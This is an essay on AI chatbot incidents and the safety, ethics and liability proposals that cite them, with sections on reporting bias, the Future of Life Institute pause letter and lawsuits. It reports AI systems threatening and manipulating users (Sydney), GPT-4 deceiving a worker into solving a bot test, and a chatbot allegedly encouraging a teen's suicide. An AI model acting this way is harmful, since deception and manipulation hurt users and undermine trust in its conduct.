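Memorable failures are more likely than common ones to reach public incident databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to capture the report, and the report has to fall within its scope. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an obscure one has a 50% chance. Their chances of reaching the database are then 53% and 1.6%, so a moderate bias at each step compounds into a 34-fold difference.

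Mengesha and colleagues' example of an incident likely to be recorded is an American chatbot that produces a shocking output, goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker. This could describe Sydney or Grok. Their example of one likely to go unrecorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. People who rank remedies by the scandals they remember will therefore tend to overrate those that address chatbot outbursts.

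Larger collections of incidents reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that databases built on press coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account. It also notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that someone can report.

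Trends in the number of incidents are just as hard to interpret. More public interest in AI produces more reports, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger effect. Even a correct count would depend on both how dangerous chatbots are and how many people use them. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own product. If these estimates are roughly right, chatbots became safer per conversation but did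 more harm in total, and a campaigner could truthfully cite either fact.

Hindsight makes remedies look better than they would have been. Anyone who has seen Grok call itself "MechaHitler" can easily design a test that would have caught it. But such a test would have helped only if a tester who had not seen those posts had thought to try similar prompts, and if the company had acted on the result. The same caution applies to the Indian complaints about Sydney, which stand out now because people went looking for them.

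The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of incidents as proof of safety. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still have had a probability of 39%, so the record was compatible with a very high risk. A lack of known incidents is informative only if people would probably have learned of a problem. Sydney's managers heard of no hostile behaviour for a year, but this proved little because complaints existed and had not reached the people who needed them. If only much stronger systems could pose a danger, we would expect no incidents with today's systems whether or not the danger is real, so the absence of incidents has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

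### Harms that have not happened yet

Many ethics researchers object to making any policy from indirect evidence of this kind. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models and cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. The paper's listed authors replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that the letter steered debate towards imagined "powerful digital minds". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that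 "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Part of this objection is the familiar charge of distraction. Häggström found little evidence for it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

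Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation they could accept. They say nobody can give one for a probability of extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%.

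Safety researchers reply that some harms are too severe to wait for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about evidence in general: nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. They accept estimates of asteroid risk because those also rest on physics. Still, the lack of a theory does not make the risk small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed.

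Casper and colleagues offer the most useful approach, which is to require different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Process rules produce missing evidence and usually cost much less, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule. By this standard, a modest update like the one from 20% to 27% might justify making a company report how it tested a chatbot, but a licence that lets a regulator forbid a model needs a stronger case.

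## Tracing each proposal to the incident it cites

Most campaigners already have a proposal when a chatbot misbehaves, and the incident gives them an audience. A proposal published just after an incident may therefore not be a response to it. To tell whether it is, one has to look at the incident's role in the argument. The incident is the reason for the proposal if the argument would fail without it. It is an illustration if the proposal mentions it but would have been the same without it. Surprisingly often, the proposal does not mention the incident at all.

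### Safety proposals after Sydney

The most direct link between Sydney and compute oversight comes from Britain. In early 2023, a review for the government recommended investing in computing power. Five researchers, including two at GovAI and one at OpenAI, objected that it had ignored how to govern that power. In their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and "in particular" Bing's chatbot had shown deceptive and harmful behaviour, and had caught the public's attention in a way no earlier advance in AI had.

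They then suggested that companies should have to report training runs above a very high compute threshold, and perhaps later apply for a licence. Firms that rent out large amounts of compute would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Researchers using government computers would face stricter conditions the more compute they wanted. Academics would get access to companies' models to examine them.

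Whittlestone and colleagues used Sydney only as a recent example to illustrate their argument that systems trained with a great deal of compute develop abilities nobody can predict. For the details of the reporting scheme, they referred readers to evidence submitted to the review in 2022, months before Sydney's release. Sydney is a poor example if rushed product development would explain its behaviour just as well.

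In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came out about five weeks after Sydney, Bing's chatbot, made headlines, and about 31,800 people eventually signed it. Neither the letter nor its references mention Sydney or Bing, which is odd because the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and had just given the public a vivid reason to worry about it. Under *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, one commenter complained that the letter lacked concrete reasons for concern, and another, the philosopher Marcus Arvan, brought up Sydney's threats.

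The institute may have had good reason to leave Sydney out, since the pause would not have affected it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. The FAQs also give different examples of danger. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a freelance worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

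On 12 April the institute set out what governments should do, in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It made seven recommendations:

1. compulsory outside audits and certification
2. conditions on access to computing power
3. national AI agencies
4. liability for harm caused by AI
5. measures to prevent and track leaks of models
6. more public money for technical safety research
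7. standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content.

The institute doesn't mention Sydney here either, and most of these ideas predate it. The institute modelled the audits on the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 and took its design for a national agency from a Brookings Institution article of December 2021. For monitoring compute, it cited evidence that Whittlestone and others submitted on 8 August 2022, six months before Microsoft released Sydney. The recommendation about leaks is the one most closely tied to a single event. In March 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users, and the institute argued that hidden marks in models would help companies trace whoever leaked them.

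### What ethics researchers answered

The best-known ethics statements of that spring responded to the pause letter rather than to Sydney. In one, published on 31 March, the Stochastic Parrots researchers called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour. In a passage quoted in Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), they said the letter did not surprise them because they regarded the institute behind it as "longtermist". They meant that it was attached to a vision of the far future in which people colonise space and create trillions of digital minds.

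In the passage that Fox Business quoted, however, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. Gebru had been working on datasheets for training data since 2018. The ethics researchers' main requests therefore also predate Sydney.

The Stochastic Parrots paper has a better claim than the pause letter to have anticipated Sydney. It warned that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", a passage Willison (2023) posted on 15 March 2023. The paper also called for developers to understand and model the effects of such systems to block foreseeable harm. Sydney, which declared its love for a journalist, is a fair example of what it warned about.

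Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, also told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. A donation of that size is a reason for suspicion, but the institute gave Musk's own company, xAI, a failing grade in its July 2026 safety index, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

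Other ethics organisations made similar requests without mentioning an incident. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the letter missed the dominance of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and companies' exaggerated claims about their products. She wanted immediate "regulation and enforcement". Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) called for binding rules modelled on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles that the White House published in October 2022. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender mentioned Bing only as a product that had incorporated ChatGPT. They warned about deepfake pornography almost two years before Grok's image editor caused a scandal over it.

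Bender's testimony to Congress may explain why ethics researchers drew so little from the Sydney incident. Bender argued that people supply the meaning when they read a machine's output, and that those who forget this can worry about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". On this view, it is a mistake to treat a chatbot's threats as a sign of what it might do. This position is defensible, but it left some good evidence unused. Users in India had apparently complained about the same behaviour before Microsoft released the product, and accountability researchers study companies that ignore complaints.

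### Who did argue from Sydney

The clearest example of a proposal that rests on Sydney is in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which Gary Marcus, who belongs to neither camp, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, wrote in the month of the release. They opened with the chatbot's threats and its attempt to break up Kevin Roose's marriage, and argued that Microsoft had probably known of disturbing incidents before launch. They also wrote that competition between Microsoft and Google was pushing both to release products without enough vetting.

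They rejected leaving companies alone because social media firms had so often disregarded the consequences of their products. They also rejected a ban on AI research, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed, because it would sacrifice the benefits to science and medicine. Instead, they proposed letting research continue under rules but pausing releases to hundreds of millions of people until governments had a framework for safety. They modeled this on the testing of medicines, in which a company starts with a small trial and moves to a larger one only after regulators have seen enough evidence. They also wanted severe penalties for misuse and more disclosure from companies about how they decide to release products.

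Marcus and Rempel Garner's proposal is almost the reverse of the pause letter, which would have stopped the training of new models and left existing products alone. Marcus still signed the letter a month later. Sydney was a failure of a released product, so it is better evidence for controlling releases than for controlling training. The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because Microsoft did begin with a limited group of testers. Marcus and Rempel Garner would have added an outsider with the power to decide when that group could grow.

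Timnit Gebru asked for something similar in the *60 Minutes* broadcast about Sydney. She told CBS News that drug companies have to run clinical trials and report side effects, and that agencies inspect food, but that nothing comparable exists for much of what the technology industry builds. She wanted companies to disclose "what kind of tests you've done", a product's side effects and whom it harms. In the same programme, Brad Smith of Microsoft said he would probably support a "digital regulatory commission". Gebru was talking about the industry in general, and the broadcaster put her remarks next to Sydney, so the incident at most illustrates her proposal.

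### After Grok

In July 2025, in the same week that Grok praised Hitler, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI made the same complaint as Marks. Barak also criticised Grok's "companion mode" for worsening emotional dependence on chatbots, a harm that ethics researchers might also have raised.

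These complaints concerned Grok 4, but the Hitler posts came from its predecessor, so a safety report on Grok 4 would have revealed nothing about the edit to the earlier model's system prompt. Nolan does report a connection between the two models. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme that its predecessor had inspired, and sometimes gave that as its name. Marks was thinking instead of how Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

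Neither Marks nor Barak appears to have asked for a law. They appealed to industry custom, and xAI had also signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that included publishing information about risks. Some weeks later the company published a risk framework and its first model card, but these did not reassure at least one critic from the safety side. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the framework because its main test for loss of control was whether a model lied less than half the time on an honesty benchmark.

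Members of Congress asked xAI about both its testing and its training data, so their questions drew on both agendas. Civil-society groups made more specific requests. In August 2025 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) and 31 other organisations wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. They asked it to stop agencies from buying or using Grok. Gebru's institute, DAIR, also signed the letter.

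The groups based this request on Grok's record, listing its "white genocide" remarks, its doubts about the Holocaust, its "MechaHitler" posts and its sexual images of people who had not consented. They relied on the Trump administration's own rules, including an executive order against "woke AI" that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. They also cited a memorandum that requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. Public Citizen also quoted the word "reckless" as evidence, which brought a complaint that began with safety staff at rival companies into a letter that DAIR signed.

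The government instead reached an agreement that made Grok available to every federal agency. More than 20 organisations objected in October, as Public Citizen's *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation* recounts. After the image editor scandal, the groups wrote again in Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2 February 2026), asking the office to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies came to approve it, and require disclosure of all safety tests and red-teaming results. DAIR signed this letter too.

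A proposal can be based directly on an incident and still do little to address it. A ban on federal purchases would have protected agencies from an unreliable product and cost xAI some revenue, but Grok would still have posted the same things on X. The remedy in the letters is the closest to enforcing existing law, but that law governs what the government buys, not what companies may release.

The Consumer Federation of America targeted the harm more directly. On 15 August 2025 it led fifteen groups in asking authorities to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's separate app for making images and videos, because an xAI employee had said it could "do nudity" and make realistic videos of people. On 5 January 2026, during the scandal, its *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) repeated the request. The renewed request went to the Federal Trade Commission, the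 Federal Communications Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general, according to the federation's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026).

This request also predates the incident it cites, but here that strengthens the case, because the groups had warned about a particular company, kind of product and abuse more than four months before the abuse happened on a huge scale. Lawfare likewise described Grok's failures as foreseeable, since technical experts and civil-society groups had warned the White House about its safeguards. By contrast, the compute proposal of August 2022 concerned very large training runs in general, so a search engine's hostile replies are weak evidence for it.

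The table sets out how the main proposals relate to the incidents.

| Who asked, and for what | Role of the incident | Earlier origin |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and colleagues: reporting or licensing of large training runs | Sydney is an illustration | Evidence to the same review, August 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute: a six-month pause in training | None mentioned | OpenAI had recently suggested that limits might one day be necessary |
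| Future of Life Institute: seven recommendations, including audits and liability | Sydney is absent; the LLaMA leak is the reason for one of them | EU draft law and Brookings article, 2021; compute evidence, 2022 |
| DAIR: transparency, accountability and protection of workers | Sydney is absent; a reply to the pause letter | Datasheets, 2018; Stochastic Parrots, 2021 |
| Data & Society: binding rules based on rights | None mentioned | White House blueprint, October 2022 |
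| Marcus and Rempel Garner: staged release, as for medicines | Sydney is the reason | Existing rules for medicines |
| Public Citizen: no federal use of Grok | Grok's outputs are the reason | Federal rules from earlier in 2025 |
| Consumer Federation of America: investigation of xAI | Grok's images are the reason for the renewed request | First request, August 2025 |

Sydney had much less influence on the policy proposals of either AI ethics or AI safety researchers than its fame suggests. The Grok episodes had more influence, perhaps because they had identifiable victims and existing rules seemed to apply.

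### How much the agendas overlap

The usual division between ethics and safety remedies fits these documents only roughly. The Future of Life Institute asked for liability and audits, usually classed as ethics remedies, in more detail than any of that spring's ethics statements. It wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable, even if they had been careful. A developer and a company that used its model could share liability for the same harm if the developer had authorised the use. This would suit a case like Sydney, which involved both OpenAI and Microsoft.

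Ethics researchers also borrowed from safety researchers. Gebru's comparison with drug trials amounts to a request for testing before release, and DAIR signed a letter that demanded red-teaming results. In 2023, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both need urgent attention.

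Some of this agreement is only in the wording. By audits, the Future of Life Institute meant that outside examiners would check a model for dangers such as its use in weapons, and could withhold the certificate the model needed for release. This is closer to licensing than to an examination of how a company treats people. The institute also recommended regulating compute, a proposal that does not appear in the ethics statements of that spring.

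Licensing divides the two sides more sharply. In October 2023, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, from the youth-led group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, called for tiered federal licences with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The two groups rejected what they called a "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes. This would not satisfy critics such as Myers West. Quoted in AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she had already said she feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies hold a licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when something goes wrong. A government could answer this by imposing liability as well as requiring licences, but she is right that a company can use a licence to deflect blame.

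### How separate the researchers are

Academic research appears more divided than the policy documents. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model to check the matches. To map collaboration, they linked coauthors and left out anyone who appeared only once, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564.

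In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields were also further apart than chance would predict. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were within five co-authorship steps of each other. The figure was 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same people.

By the study's own count, 51% of the 4,564 authors matched keywords from both lists, so about half of them belong wholly to neither field. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author, stayed within the field. These rates produce exactly the study's overall figure of 83.1% if only two groups exist. The calculation therefore seems to have either excluded the authors who matched both lists or assigned each of them to one field, and both choices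 would make the fields look more separate than they are.

The study's claim that only a few people connect the fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% with the safety and ethics labels shuffled. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody. People who never write a paper together can also still sign the same letter or want the same law.

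Roytburg and Miller also identify a complaint from each side that may help keep them apart. Engineers object that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to turn into changes to a model. Ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative future risks distracts from present harms.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Critics fear that warnings about extinction divert money, talent and regulators' attention, so that fairness for marginalised groups has to wait until a speculative problem is solved. Myers West accuses industry figures of talking about superhuman machines in order to "position accountability right out into the future".

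Swoboda and colleagues question whether the warnings caused the effects that critics attribute to them. ChatGPT's success could explain both the rush of investment in AI and the alarm about where it might lead, in which case the alarm did not cause the rush. They also note that companies worry a lot about immediate harms because these damage their brands. They concede that talk could be a distraction if it concerned only imaginary future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

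The best direct evidence comes from experiments on the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people for three online studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

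Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about present harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could easily be due to chance.

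One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for the number of hypotheses they had tested, Hoes and Gilardi calculated a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05 for treating a result as more than chance. The larger third study gives a better reason to doubt the result than this narrow miss does, because it found no such drop. The rating there rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11.

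In the third study, participants in every group, including those who had read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. However, reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public, who do not decide which cases a regulator opens or which research a foundation funds.

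*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI systems as if they were human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the idea that warnings about extinction distract individuals from present harms. It says the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the critics' main worry. To settle that, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and enforcement cases before and after a wave of such warnings, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT's arrival. Until then, the claim that safety campaigns have reduced protection for victims of present harms remains plausible but unproven.

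## Product liability tested against the incidents

Both research communities have asked for liability, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers want companies held responsible for harm they have already caused, while safety researchers hope the prospect of large payouts will make developers more careful. Liability is also the most readily available remedy in the United States. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, as the country's default means of governing the most capable AI. One can therefore ask whether anyone could have won a lawsuit over each incident.

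### What a claimant has to show

A product liability plaintiff must show that the thing in question was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot counts as a product. American courts have generally refused to apply product liability to ideas, words and images. In one case, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But a Florida court accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product because the claim was about the app's design, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit somebody.

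A product can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, like one cracked bottle in a batch. It has a design defect if every copy is more dangerous than it needs to be, which claimants usually prove by describing a safer design the maker could have used. It has a warning defect if its maker failed to warn people about a danger. Most complaints about chatbots concern design or warnings. Grok's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025 might be an exception. If somebody changed the system prompt without permission, as xAI said, the result resembles a manufacturing defect.

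Causation is hard to prove because the injury nearly always depends partly on what a person did, whether that was a user typing the request or a reader acting on the reply. Companies argue that this person caused the harm. Courts often ask whether the company should have foreseen what the person would do.

Product liability covers bodily injury and property damage, but usually not fear, insult or embarrassment alone. People who suffer only these have to turn to other areas of law, such as defamation or privacy.

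### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a claimant could prove all this, the company can argue that the law bars the claim. In the United States it may invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including court-awarded damages. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive speech, and the company can try to assert that right for them. The argument then depends on whether text that no person wrote is speech.

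In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested a distinction that may matter here. A company that writes an algorithm to remove posts expressing a particular view is carrying out its own expressive choice. If it asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what is hateful, perhaps no human has made such a choice.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 offers a different defence, because it bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X. The protection doesn't cover material that the company helped to create. A chatbot's replies are composed by the company's own model, so Section 230 is a poor fit for them. A company could argue that the user's prompt supplied the substance, but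 this is hard to maintain when the model added the offending part.

The law on Section 230 defences for chatbots is probably less settled than Stan (2026) suggested in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, which reported in June that courts had already rejected them. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to 25 October 2026 and found only one substantive ruling on harm from a chatbot. The main defences in that case were free speech and the argument that the app was not a product.

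### Threats and antisemitic posts

A claimant could argue that Sydney was defective. Microsoft's later limit of five messages per chat suggests that a safer design was available and cheap. In a US federal court, a claimant cannot use a later fix to prove that the original design was defective, but can use it to prove that the fix was feasible if the company denies this. The complaints from India would help show that Microsoft should have foreseen the hostility.

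A product liability claim over Sydney's behaviour would fail for lack of an injury. Sydney urged Kevin Roose to leave his wife and threatened users, but nobody appears to have been physically harmed or lost property. It also claimed to have evidence tying an Associated Press reporter to a murder, but it said this in a chat with the reporter, and defamation requires a false statement to reach a third person. Product liability would have compensated nobody, and a company that expects no claims has little financial reason to prevent such behaviour. The incident, though alarming, therefore gives the remedy no direct support.

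xAI traced Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to three lines of the system prompt, so the defect is unusually easy to identify. Finding a plaintiff is harder, because the posts insulted Jews in general, and American defamation law gives individual members of a large group no claim when somebody insults the whole group. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for much stronger liability than exists today, but even he accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems spreading misinformation.

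xAI would also have a better free-speech defence than most chatbot makers. It had instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, which looks more like a company's own expressive choice than a reply that no one at the company had anticipated. If courts adopt Barrett's distinction, the companies that steer a chatbot's opinions most deliberately may be the hardest to sue over them. That would be a perverse result for anyone who wants liability to prevent a repetition of July 2025.

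### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The one substantive ruling concerns a death, an injury that the law clearly compensates. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide, and she alleged that long, intimate conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused his death.

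In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was ruling on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

Conway divided the complaint into two parts to decide whether the app was a product. Garcia objected to things the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, alleging that it did not check users' ages, gave them no proper way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations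 had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

This division is workable for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character writes, but much less clear for human mannerisms. Engineers chose the character's way of talking as a feature, but it is also part of what the character expresses, and another judge might treat it as protected expression.

Conway was more tentative about free speech. She decided that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She thought the output was closer to Barrett's example of a company that leaves decisions to an AI tool.

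Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised it for suggesting that a chatbot's replies might not be speech, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* complained of a "cursory analysis" in an area where courts had for decades dismissed similar claims against other media. They have a point about output, because a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the government would raise a free-speech problem regardless of who or what wrote the words. But their objection has little force against a claim about a missing age check, and Conway could have let that part of the case proceed without doubting that the output was speech.

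The ruling also affects who might have to pay. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Conway allowed her to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component part, and for aiding and abetting. If other courts follow Conway, somebody injured by a chatbot like Sydney might be able to sue OpenAI, which supplied the model, as well as Microsoft, which built the product. The claim against OpenAI would depend on how far it had taken part in building the model into the product, or whether the model itself was defective.

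No jury heard the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early victories of this kind might offer claimants "false hope". According to Moen, the parties reported a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, and on 15 October Garcia and her fellow claimant dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. The terms are not on the public docket. The settlement may have compensated Garcia's family, but a trial would also have exposed what the company knew.

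Three days before that dismissal, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would seek a sale. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue. The following year, its founders and dozens of other employees left for Google under a deal worth $2.7 billion to the startup (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

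A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits and leaves people with unpaid injury claims waiting alongside other unsecured creditors. In one group of cases, a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before the filing. Someone who discovers an injury next year will be in a much weaker position. The threat of a lawsuit also loses its effect on a startup that is running out of money, because the owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Possible remedies include suing a richer supplier, such as Google, and making insurance compulsory.

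Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Stan counted over 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) described five new private complaints in one week of October, along with eight from state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a group of three suits that week, including a claim over the death of a 15-year-old. These lawsuits don't establish liability, but they do make the risk costly, since even a company that expects to win has to pay its lawyers.

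### Grok's altered photographs

The design of Grok's image editor injured identifiable people, and X's later restrictions show that a safer design was feasible. But most of the injury was humiliation and loss of privacy, which product liability compensates poorly, so the most developed private claim relies on other law.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. Users had prompted Grok to make images of her in a bikini and a video that she describes as showing her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* that Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. The central dispute, as in product liability cases, is whether a company is responsible for what its design enabled users to do.

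The company, now owned by Musk's SpaceX and called SpaceXSI, answered in a written defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that sensible people would recognise the remaining images as fictitious, so Asato could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also argues that it did not determine what users typed.

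The argument about fakery may succeed legally, because it is unclear how far a right to privacy covers invented scenes. But it explains the harm poorly, since a woman can suffer when a sexual image of her circulates, whether or not viewers think it is real. The argument about prompts depends on what Grok did with them. According to Asato, the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own, took images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls. If that is right, the company will find it hard to argue that it only supplied a tool for others to use.

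Asato is seeking damages and an order that would require "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her. The order could do more than compensation, since Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after xAI announced its restrictions in January, even when users warned that the people pictured had not consented.

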